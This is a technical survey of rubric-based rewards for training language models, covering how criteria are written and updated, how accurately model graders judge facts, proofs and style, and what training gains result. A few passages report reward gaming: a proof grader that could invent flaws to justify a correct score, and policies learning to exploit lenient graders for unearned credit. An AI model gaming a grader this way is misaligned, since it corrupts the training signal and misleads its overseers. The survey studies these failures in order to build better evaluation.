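A grader should be able to apply a criterion without already knowing the answer. The rubric-writing prompt in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives "Names a 2010 Nobel Prize winner" as a bad example, because the grader would have to remember who won. The improved version lists the acceptable names. Even experts don't always write criteria that meet this standard. One of the glyoxal criteria requires "a valid step to form a diene" and gives two reactions as examples. If a response proposes a third reaction, the grader needs to know enough chemistry to decide whether it is valid. The grader could check whether the response claims an aldol condensation just by reading the response.

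Each criterion should also test only one thing. Li and colleagues print part of a rubric for a patient who had ankle surgery and wants to know why the foot turns red when it is on the floor. One criterion, worth 10 points, requires the response to name both circulatory changes after surgery and gravity as the likely cause. Another, worth 8, requires it to explain how gravity makes blood pool in the foot and to contrast this with raising the leg. The grader must fail a criterion if any part is missing, so a response that correctly explains only the effect of gravity could earn none of the 18 points. A response that covers everything gets credit for gravity twice. The pipeline's principles forbid such bundling and overlap, but they didn't prevent either in this rubric.

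Lists of examples are an exception to the rule about missing parts. Li and colleagues illustrate this in their grading instructions with a criterion about the side effects of iron tablets, "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". A response that mentions only cramps, which isn't on the list, still passes. This leaves room for good answers the criterion's author didn't foresee, but it also lets a response earn full credit for naming one minor item from a list of warning signs.

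Criteria should be specific to the prompt. The ankle rubric, for example, requires the response to connect the redness to the patient's surgery and time in a cast, which generic advice about circulation would not do. But a criterion is too specific if it demands details just because the reference response contained them. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) guards against this by telling its model to allow valid alternatives and not to require extra length or detail that the task leaves open. A concise answer that fulfills the task should be able to pass every criterion. The ankle rubric would not meet this standard, because the patient asked only why the foot turns red, yet a full score also requires remarks on nerve damage, physical therapy and self-care.

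Finally, a criterion should separate good answers from excellent ones. If every response in a group meets a criterion, or every response fails it, the criterion doesn't affect their ranking. Whether a criterion separates responses therefore depends on the policy as well as the wording, and it changes during training.

### Why fixed rubrics go stale

Early in training, a basic criterion may separate the responses well. As the policy improves, more responses meet the criterion, until it no longer distinguishes between them. The policy also develops behaviors that the rubric's author never saw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a criterion that the response mentions limewater turning milky. One response usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant detail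 about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, so the reward doesn't favor the useful addition.

The paper puts an upper limit on the harm from missing criteria. Suppose the true quality of a response is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. The training gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the policy, then differs from the ideal one by at most

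S × W

where W is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs, and S measures how strongly the policy's log-probabilities respond to changes in its parameters (the root mean square of their gradient). Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. The result assumes that the grader's verdicts are correct and that the added criteria belong on the true list. An invented requirement would add an error of its own.

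The method, OnlineRubrics, looks for missing criteria throughout training. For each prompt, the current policy and an older version of it each write eight responses. The older version can be the starting model or the policy from the previous step. A language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs, with the existing rubric in view, and proposes criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover. It then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria to add to the human-written ones.

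For the glyoxal question, one of the new criteria was "Include explicit experimental reaction monitoring procedures to validate each reaction stage." Another required the response to stay in one language throughout, because policies sometimes switch languages during training. A chemist would be unlikely to think of that criterion. The model had some help, since its prompt included an instruction to look out for language switching.

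Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was trained separately on general and expert prompts. The first two columns below show the weighted share of human-written criteria that the trained models' responses met on new prompts. AlpacaEval is a separate benchmark in which a judge model compares responses with those of a baseline model. The AlpacaEval results are for the models trained on general prompts.

| Rubric used in training | General prompts | Expert prompts | AlpacaEval win rate |
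| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 |
| Model-written, from the prompt | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| Human-written, plus a fixed general list | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step's policy | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 |

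Online updating added 2.2 points on general prompts and 2.3 on expert ones. Much of that gain doesn't seem to depend on updating the criteria as the policy changes, because the criteria in the fifth row, which came from single responses by the starting model, did nearly as well on both sets of prompts. The comparisons made a larger difference on AlpacaEval, but longer responses probably explain part of that. The win rate rises from 46.4 with human-written rubrics to 55.0 with online updating, but only from 28.0 to 30.4 when AlpacaEval corrects for length. After that correction, training on the human-written rubrics alone brought no improvement over the starting model's 28.2.

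DR Tulu also updates its rubrics at every training step, but it compares all the current responses to a prompt at once. GPT-4.1 receives the responses, the search results behind them and the existing criteria. It writes positive criteria for strengths or newly found facts that the rubric doesn't cover, and negative criteria for undesirable patterns that several responses share. For example, a negative criterion can discourage the policy from copying passages word for word from its sources, which could raise its citation score.

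To keep the list from growing without limit, DR Tulu drops added criteria that give every response the same score. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only the highest-ranked ones. The original search-based criteria stay throughout training, which protects some basic requirements from removal once every response meets them. But scores also vary widely when a grader judges a criterion erratically, so ranking by spread may keep some criteria because they are hard to judge.

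The evolving criteria raised the average over three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with the search-based criteria alone, and the gap widened during training. OnlineRubrics had a similar gain on held-out criteria, though on a different task and with a different way of choosing which criteria to keep. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised DR Tulu's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so the evolving criteria account for only a small part of its improvement.

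The model that writes the new criteria doesn't have to be much stronger than the policy. Shao and colleagues replaced both the writer and the grader with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built DR Tulu from. After 1,000 steps, the policy had gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when GPT models wrote the criteria and did the grading. A model of the same strength as the policy can still write useful criteria because it can compare several attempts, while the policy produces each attempt without access to the others.

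### Expert time against coverage

Human-written rubrics beat model-written ones on seven of nine measures in the OnlineRubrics experiments. That appears to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that the two work about equally well. A likely reason is that the model writing their rubrics was given reference answers, while the one writing the OnlineRubrics baseline was given only the question. If so, giving a model a good expert answer can save much of the work of writing criteria, and that answer may already exist in a textbook or dataset.

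Model-written rubrics can also cover far more prompts. RubricHub has about 26 times as many prompts as the OnlineRubrics project's human-written collection, and it spans fields for which no single team would have enough experts. But the criteria may not be strict enough. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, had people revise rubrics for 200 training examples and compared the results with rubrics from three models. Scores from the different rubrics mostly agreed, but the revised rubrics were generally stricter because people tightened criteria that were too permissive or vague. Revising a sample takes much less expert time than writing every rubric, and it shows which kinds of criteria the model tends to get wrong.

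Updating rubrics during training saves expert time but needs more computation. Three passes over the 1,864 expert prompts, with eight comparisons per prompt in each pass, require about 45,000 calls to the model that writes the criteria. The grader scores about 89,000 responses over the same passes, so the updates increase the number of calls by roughly half.

Changing the rubric also makes progress harder to measure. A policy's score may fall because its answers got worse or because the criteria got harder. Shan and Shao warn that when the policy and its criteria change together, each can reinforce the other's errors, and the criteria can drift from what users need. Both projects therefore measured their gains on benchmarks or human-written criteria that stayed fixed. Shao and colleagues still found that the training runs with the highest rewards did not always produce the best models.

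## How does a grader judge facts, reasoning and finer qualities?

A well-written criterion specifies what to look for, but the grader still has to decide whether the response meets it. Finding a stated dose in an answer requires careful reading, while finding the gap in a proof requires mathematics. There may be no agreed answer about whether a response has the right tone.

Mahmoud and colleagues give the grader the prompt, the response and the whole rubric in a single call, and the grader writes a short explanation and a verdict for each criterion. When a criterion describes a fault, such as "is overly verbose", the grader must mark it as met if the fault is present, so a good response fails the criterion. This reversal may help explain the poor accuracy that Li and colleagues reported on RubricHub's fault criteria.

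### Facts

The simplest way to have a grader check a fact is to state it in the rubric. The grader then needs no medical knowledge to see whether a response recommends about 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate in the first four hours. It can still disagree with a human reader. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Gemini-3-Flash on college chemistry exams that people had already marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Its verdicts matched theirs 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% when the prompt included five marked answers. An older and much smaller model, fine-tuned on marked answers from the same exams, had reached 86.8%. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how strictly these markers read each criterion, which a grader can learn only from examples.

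This kind of check covers only the facts that the rubric mentions. Claim-by-claim checking covers the rest of the response too. It began as a way to evaluate finished models, with FActScore in 2023 and VeriScore in 2024. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe the procedure that such methods share:

1. A model splits the response into small claims, each of which is either true or false.
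2. A search engine or another retrieval tool finds documents relevant to the claims.
3. A model decides whether the documents support each claim.
4. The number of supported claims, divided by the total, gives the response's factual precision.

The invented sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" contains four claims: her place of birth, her year of birth, the number of prizes and their subject. The last is false because one prize was for chemistry, so the sentence scores 0.75.

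The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per response, which is too slow for training runs that score many thousands of responses. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran the steps in parallel and reduced the time to under five seconds.

Precision doesn't measure omissions, so a response with one correct fact scores as high as a response with fifty. It doesn't measure relevance either. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore added terms for detail and relevance to their reward. A later section covers the effects. Advice is also hard to check this way. A model extracting factual claims may skip a dangerous instruction such as "Give all 780 milliequivalents now" because it is not phrased as a claim.

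The grader in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* checks the whole answer once for contradictions with the retrieved passages, rather than judging each claim separately. The two methods differ most when the passages don't mention a claim. A claim-by-claim check counts that claim as unsupported, so it can penalize true but obscure facts. A contradiction check accepts the claim, so it can miss inventions so obscure that no retrieved page contradicts them. The grader may also overlook a small error, such as a wrong date, when it reads a long answer only once.

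Some graders check facts without any sources. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits each response into units of about a sentence, replaces pronouns so that each unit makes sense alone, and asks the grader whether each unit is correct. A unit with any error is marked wrong. The grader has to rely on what it learned in training, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that even the best models judge long answers unreliably because they hallucinate too.

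Such errors can be systematic, because the policy and the grader have usually learned from much of the same text. If a misconception is common in that text, the policy may repeat it and the grader may mark it correct. A vote among several graders won't help if they all make the same mistake, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out shared errors even for their panel of models from three companies. Retrieved documents reduce the problem if they don't repeat the misconception.

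### Reasoning

A solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark of maths and engineering problems, includes solutions that reach the right answer by coincidence, which a grader that checks only the answer accepts. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to maths problems from Qwen3-8B and had every step judged separately. Of the 388 solutions with the right answer, 194 contained at least one wrong step. In total, 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were right.

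A single reward for the whole response treats all its steps alike. Grading each step separately avoids this, but the step verdicts may be wrong. In 18 solutions with a wrong final answer, the grader marked no step as wrong.

*PRISM* (2026) uses step grading to guide a model while it answers. Under its grading prompt, the grader marks a step +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is correct but trivial, and −1 if it is wrong or depends on a wrong step. The grader then checks the final answer and passes the solution only if every step gets +1 and the answer is clearly correct. Read literally, this rule fails a correct solution that contains one trivial step.

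Xie and colleagues combine step grading with a rubric. For each criterion, the grader reports whether the solution meets it and which step it concerns. If a criterion describes an arithmetic error and the error occurs in step 4, the penalty applies only to the words of step 4. Training compares that step's score with the scores for step 4 in other solutions to the same problem. A separate reward for the final answer applies to the whole solution. On the AIME 2025 math competition, 46.7% of solutions had a correct answer and no wrong steps after this training, compared with 34.5% after training on ordinary rubric scores.

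*FaithMed* (2026), which grades medical reasoning, compares steps that started from similar evidence rather than steps with the same number, because step 4 of one solution may serve a different purpose from step 4 of another. Its criteria also depend on the type of step. The grader judges a search by how well it acquires evidence, and the steps that follow by how well they appraise and apply that evidence.

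### Proofs

Many proof problems have no final answer to match, so the grader has to judge the argument itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader for this purpose at DeepSeek and used its scores as the reward for a policy that writes proofs. The grader works without a reference solution. It describes any problems it finds and then gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, with every step clearly justified
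- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or serious gaps

These levels are the same for every problem, so the score is closer to a holistic rating than to a prompt-specific rubric. The instructions also forbid giving a score of 1 to any proof that relies on a published result without proving it.

To train the grader, mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs of contest problems. The grader earned 1 − |its score − the mathematician's score| if it followed the required format. But it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaw. Shao, Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating of its analysis, so a correct score with an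 invented flaw could earn 0.

The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The ratings came from the second grader, which also supplied part of the training reward, so they may overstate the improvement.

The policy had to grade its own work too. After each proof, it wrote an evaluation and a score in the same format, and its reward was

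0.76 × (the grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (the quality of the self-evaluation)

The self-evaluation earned full marks only if its score matched the grader's and its analysis was sound. A worthless proof could therefore earn up to 0.24 if the policy marked it 0, but nothing if the policy marked it 1.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find. Shao, Luo and colleagues had the grader analyse each new proof many times, and a second grader reviewed every analysis that reported a flaw. If the second grader confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely.

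For the hardest contests, the system revised a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then marked the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had all passed all 64 checks.

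A single verdict is much less dependable. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, again without reference solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting was more balanced, accepting 78.9% of valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of invalid ones. It both rejected the proof and identified the right errors for 55.1% of invalid proofs. Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a grader's repeated verdicts disagreed, so these proofs are harder to grade than average.

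Mathematicians annotated each of these proofs in full. In ProcessBench, an older test that *LeanPRM* (2026) describes, a grader has to find only the first wrong step. Kong and colleagues object that the first error in a proof may be a harmless slip while a later one invalidates the proof.

Their own trained grader accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. If each check has a 40% chance of detecting a fatal error and the checks are independent, at least one of the eight will detect it 98% of the time. But if each check also wrongly rejects 5% of valid proofs, the grader will reject about a third of them. Repeated checks by one model are unlikely to be fully independent, so all eight can make the same mistake.

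### Does a reference solution help?

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave graders a reference solution for each of 1,000 olympiad proofs. Humans had marked the proofs from 0 to 7, and Grayzel counted 6 or more as a pass. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the human pass-or-fail decision on 87.3% of the proofs, GPT-OSS-120B on 84.2% and Gemma-4-31B on 80.1%. Failing every proof would have matched the human decision on 65.9%.

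On a sample of 200 proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7, which cost about 100 times as much per proof as GPT-OSS-120B. But Opus's scores followed the human marks more closely across the whole scale, with a rank correlation of 0.715 against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheaper models. Grayzel therefore considers an expensive grader safer when the score itself matters. A cheap grader may be good enough for a binary reward but too imprecise for a graded one.

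A majority vote of the three cheap graders accepted 91% of the proofs that humans had passed, but humans had failed about a quarter of the proofs it accepted. Requiring all three to agree reduced that share to about one in seven, but it then accepted only 78% of the proofs that humans had passed.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared grading with and without a reference. They planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions that two experts marked from 0 to 7. Their main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two experts' marks had a kappa of 0.76. They were identical on 58% of the solutions and within one point of each other on 85%.

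Every model in the main comparison stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. But GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better without the extra material, because they often failed to follow the reference solution.

Ospanov and colleagues also tried a method in which the model, instead of giving a mark directly, writes a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then rates how fair each defence is. The method makes more attempts at the marks that look promising. For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement with the experts rose to 0.63, from 0.46 with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreement was 0.66 with both methods.

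Graders have particular trouble with partly correct proofs. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that an existing grader often scored them at one end of the scale, marking 98 almost-correct proofs as fully correct. A revised grader reduced that number to 70, but it also recognized slightly fewer of the fully correct proofs. When a grader skips the middle of the scale, the reward loses much of the partial credit it is meant to give.

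### Finer qualities

Human experts also agree more easily on a simple verdict than on a precise mark. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% in mathematics competitions that mark solutions only right or wrong, compared with 58% exact agreement on their own eight-point scale. Tone, helpfulness and style have no marking scheme as precise as an olympiad's. If a grader disagrees with one person about whether a reply sounds natural, a second person might also disagree with that person.

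Rao and Callison-Burch compared judgments of this kind using 100 artificial chatbot conversations. They included conflicting qualities, such as a reply that was wrong but naturally written, to catch graders that score every quality from a general impression. Gemini-3-Flash gave the intended verdict on factual accuracy in 87% of cases. On satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity, it chose the exact intended level only 38–58% of the time, though it was within one level 85–93% of the time.

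Part of that gap comes from the scales, because factual accuracy was a yes-or-no question and the other four had several levels. The intended labels were also open to dispute. When Rao and Callison-Burch had half of the conversations relabelled, agreement with the original labels averaged a kappa of 0.69. These explanations account less well for the grader recognising 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. Missing overlong replies matters for training because a longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria.

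Graders also disagree with each other more when a criterion calls for judgment. In another test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash graded answers from three research agents against 931 expert criteria. They disagreed on 27.9% of the verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about listing items or covering a topic in depth. Gemini was also more lenient, giving OpenAI's agent an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.62 from Claude. In training, GRPO would cancel a constant difference in leniency, but not disagreements about individual responses.

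Relevance raises a similar problem, because a sentence can be true and on topic without being needed. Ryu and colleagues tested how well five possible graders judged this *necessity* and other qualities in 40 medical responses. The reference was the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The table shows each grader's correlation with that verdict, where 1 is a perfect match.

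| Grader | Criterion met | Factually correct | Necessary | Better response overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.348 | 0.796 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.606 | 0.677 | 0.563 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.639 | 0.579 | 0.447 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.735 | 0.542 | 0.575 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.719 | 0.703 | 0.534 | 0.853 |

All five graders were less reliable at judging necessity than at judging whether a response met a criterion. With only 40 responses, small gaps such as GPT-OSS-120B's could be due to chance. A low correlation could also mean that the three reference models disagreed about what was necessary. The graders varied most on factual correctness, so a grader that applies rubrics reasonably well may still be poor at spotting false statements.

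Ryu and colleagues make necessity easier to judge by breaking it into smaller questions. The grader matches each sentence to the criteria it helps to meet. Each criterion has one point, split equally among its matching sentences, so three sentences that say the same thing get a third of a point each. The grader then sets a cut-off, and sentences with less credit than that count as unnecessary.

Ryu and colleagues tested the credit method by deleting sentences, starting with those judged unnecessary. With the credit method, they could remove about 40% of the sentences with almost no loss of rubric score. When they instead asked the grader which sentences were necessary, the score fell steadily as they deleted sentences. The test somewhat favours the credit method because the credits and the score both come from the rubric. A helpful sentence that no criterion covers still counts as unnecessary.

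### How often do graders get a criterion right?

Mahmoud and colleagues published a broader comparison of graders in May 2026. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 scientific prompts, and each grader judged the answers against their rubrics. The reference was the majority verdict of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. "Wrongly met" means the grader gave credit where the panel did not, and "wrongly unmet" means the opposite. Figures are percentages of all verdicts, so the three columns for each field add up to about 100.

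| Grader | Agrees: medicine | Agrees: science | Wrongly met: medicine | Wrongly met: science | Wrongly unmet: medicine | Wrongly unmet: science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
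| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Every grader gave unearned credit more often than it withheld earned credit, and the weakest graders were by far the most lenient. A policy can learn to exploit that leniency, as a later section explains.

The agreement rates overstate how well the graders judge, because small models' responses fail most criteria. In a related test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met only about 28% of the criteria that asked for particular content, and such criteria carry 90% of the weight in these rubrics. If the share was similar here, a grader that marked every criterion as failed would have agreed with the panel about 70% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did in medicine. By the same estimate, GPT-4o-mini, which wrongly marked a criterion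 as met in 10.3% of its verdicts, gave credit for roughly one in seven of the medical criteria that a response had failed.

A grader can agree with other models and still disagree with people. Mahmoud and colleagues compared graders with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well by always choosing the more common verdict. GPT-OSS-120B and the three panel members each scored about 80 in both fields. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as within the range of agreement between human experts on two professional benchmarks, one of them HealthBench.

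When experts supplied the reference, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only four to six points behind GPT-OSS-120B. The gap was 9 to 16 percentage points in the panel comparison, which used a different measure and different responses. Panel members agreed with the majority on 95–97% of verdicts, but some of that agreement may come from shared ways of reading criteria that human experts don't always follow.

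### When the rubric misleads the grader

All these figures rest on the assumption that the rubric contains the right criteria. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Their graders had to pick the better of two responses in difficult examples where the worse response was more polished. For each example, a model wrote five rubrics, and GPT-5 rated each from 1 to 5 on how well it captured the request and distinguished the better response. Kawabata and Sugawara kept 300 examples that had at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one poor one (rated 1 or 2).

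| Rubric given to the grader | Tulu3-8B correct | Qwen3-8B correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A poor rubric lowered the graders' accuracy by roughly 11 percentage points compared with no rubric. With a poor rubric, Tulu3-8B picked the better response less than half the time, so the rubric steered it towards the wrong one. A random rubric made little difference on average, but graders do follow rubrics, since good ones raised their accuracy and poor ones lowered it. However, GPT-5 was shown which response was better when it rated the rubrics, so the good ones were partly selected for pointing to the right choice.

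Kawabata and Sugawara then trained graders to decide whether a rubric was helpful or misleading before using it. The training examples were rubrics that had pushed the untrained model towards the right or wrong choice. If the trained grader calls a rubric misleading, it judges the responses again without the rubric. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy was 58.3% for Tulu3-8B and 78.5% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 55.0% and 74.7% for similar graders that used no rubrics.

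Better rubrics helped Tulu3-8B much more. It reached 70.4% with rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B and no training to reject misleading ones. Qwen3-8B reached 78.4% with the larger model's rubrics, almost the same as it scored after learning to reject misleading ones.

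## Do models trained on rubric scores get better?

Models trained on rubric scores almost always score higher on new rubrics. On its own, this is weak evidence that the models have improved, because the new rubrics usually resemble the training ones and the same grader often applies both. A gain is more convincing if it also appears on a measure without a rubric, such as multiple-choice questions, instructions that a program can check, or the preferences of human experts. Several studies have found such gains, but most of the gains are small.

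The answer also depends on what rubric scores are compared with. Models trained on rubric scores usually do better than models trained on holistic scores. Fewer studies compare rubric scores with a binary reward, and their results are mixed.

### Compared with a holistic score

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 prompts each, medical for one and scientific for the other. GPT-4o-mini graded all the responses. The best version used implicit aggregation, in which the grader gives one rating based on the whole rubric. The two baselines used holistic scores, given either without a rubric or for how well the response compared with a reference answer.

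The medical policies were then tested on HealthBench, and the scientific ones on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. In relative terms, the best rubric version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than the policy trained on plain holistic scores. For a policy that answers 35% of the questions correctly, a 7% relative gain means about 2.5 more correct answers per hundred. The advantage over the baseline with reference answers was small.

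GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench test. As the previous section described, it gives credit for roughly one in seven of the medical criteria that a response fails. A policy that has learned which kinds of vague answers get this undeserved credit will get it on the test too. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem, since each question has a known answer. Gunjal and colleagues also averaged that result over ten runs with the options shuffled.

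A second experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The policies were trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| Holistic score | 23.9% |
| Holistic score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
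| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Giving the grader either a reference answer or a rubric raised the trained model's score by about eight points over plain holistic grading. Rubrics written from reference answers raised it by twelve. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubrics significantly surpassed holistic grading with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Anyone who already has good reference answers can get much of the benefit without writing rubrics.

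Physicians' rubrics did no better than model-written ones, even though the test used physicians' rubrics. The gap of about one point is too small to interpret, because two similar runs in Gunjal and colleagues' paper scored 35.9% and 37.2%. In the second set of runs, removing all the criteria about faults left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

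The choice of rubric writer made only a modest difference. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. Even rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is no larger than the policy, led to a score of 31.9%.

Rubrics seem to help small graders most. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 physician-approved answers and had OpenAI's o3 make a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning. Graders of different sizes then rated both versions. With a rubric, every grader gave the better version the higher rating more often, and the smaller graders improved most. Results from training were less regular:

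| Grader used in training | Without rubrics | With rubrics | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

The smallest grader gained the most, but the next smallest gained almost nothing. There is only one figure per grader and there were no repeated runs, so this is weak evidence for a general rule about grader size.

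### Checklists for everyday requests

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, made a similar comparison for the requests people send to chatbots. A model wrote checklists for 130,000 of them, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored two responses to each from 0 to 100 on every item. The researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. If a program could check the item, such as whether a keyword appears, they included its verdict in the average.

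Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs and makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item, because the model learns little from pairs of nearly equal quality.

With checklist grading, the policy improved on all five benchmarks. When the same 72-billion-parameter grader gave one overall score instead, the policy got worse on four of them. In one example of how an overall score can fail, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and one response is correct while the other is a jumble of fragments from several languages. The grader gave both responses an overall score of 100. With the checklist, which asks whether the translation is accurate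 and complete, it gave the correct one 95.2 and the jumble 0.

The paper's title claims more than its results support, because checklists did better than the reward model at following explicit requirements but worse at general conversation. On FollowBench, which tests whether responses satisfy a growing list of constraints, training with checklists raised the share of responses that met all of them from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training with Skywork, a leading reward model, lowered it to 69.5%. On AlpacaEval, which uses ordinary requests, Skywork raised the win rate from 33.5% to 44.8%, while checklists raised it only to 36.2%.

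How a model wrote the checklists also mattered. The successful checklists listed ways that responses of varying quality could fail. Training on checklists written from the request alone lowered the average on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, from 77.3 to 76.9. Viswanathan and colleagues also had to add one general criterion to every checklist, because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

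### What human experts preferred

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans and had people judge the result. Research plans are hard to check because carrying one out can take months. The team used a model to extract a research goal and ten criteria from each of 6,872 published machine-learning papers. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Its criteria included a requirement stated in the goal, that the method be fully automated, and one the goal left out, that the method explore a wide range of tool uses.

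A frozen copy of the untrained policy graded each plan. For each criterion, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost, and listed any violations. The plan met the criterion only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or had the wrong format. Without the word limit, plans grew much longer during training.

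Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes per comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose it 31 times and the untrained model's plan twice. The trained model's plans had an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the untrained model's. The gain is modest, but it doesn't depend on any model's grading.

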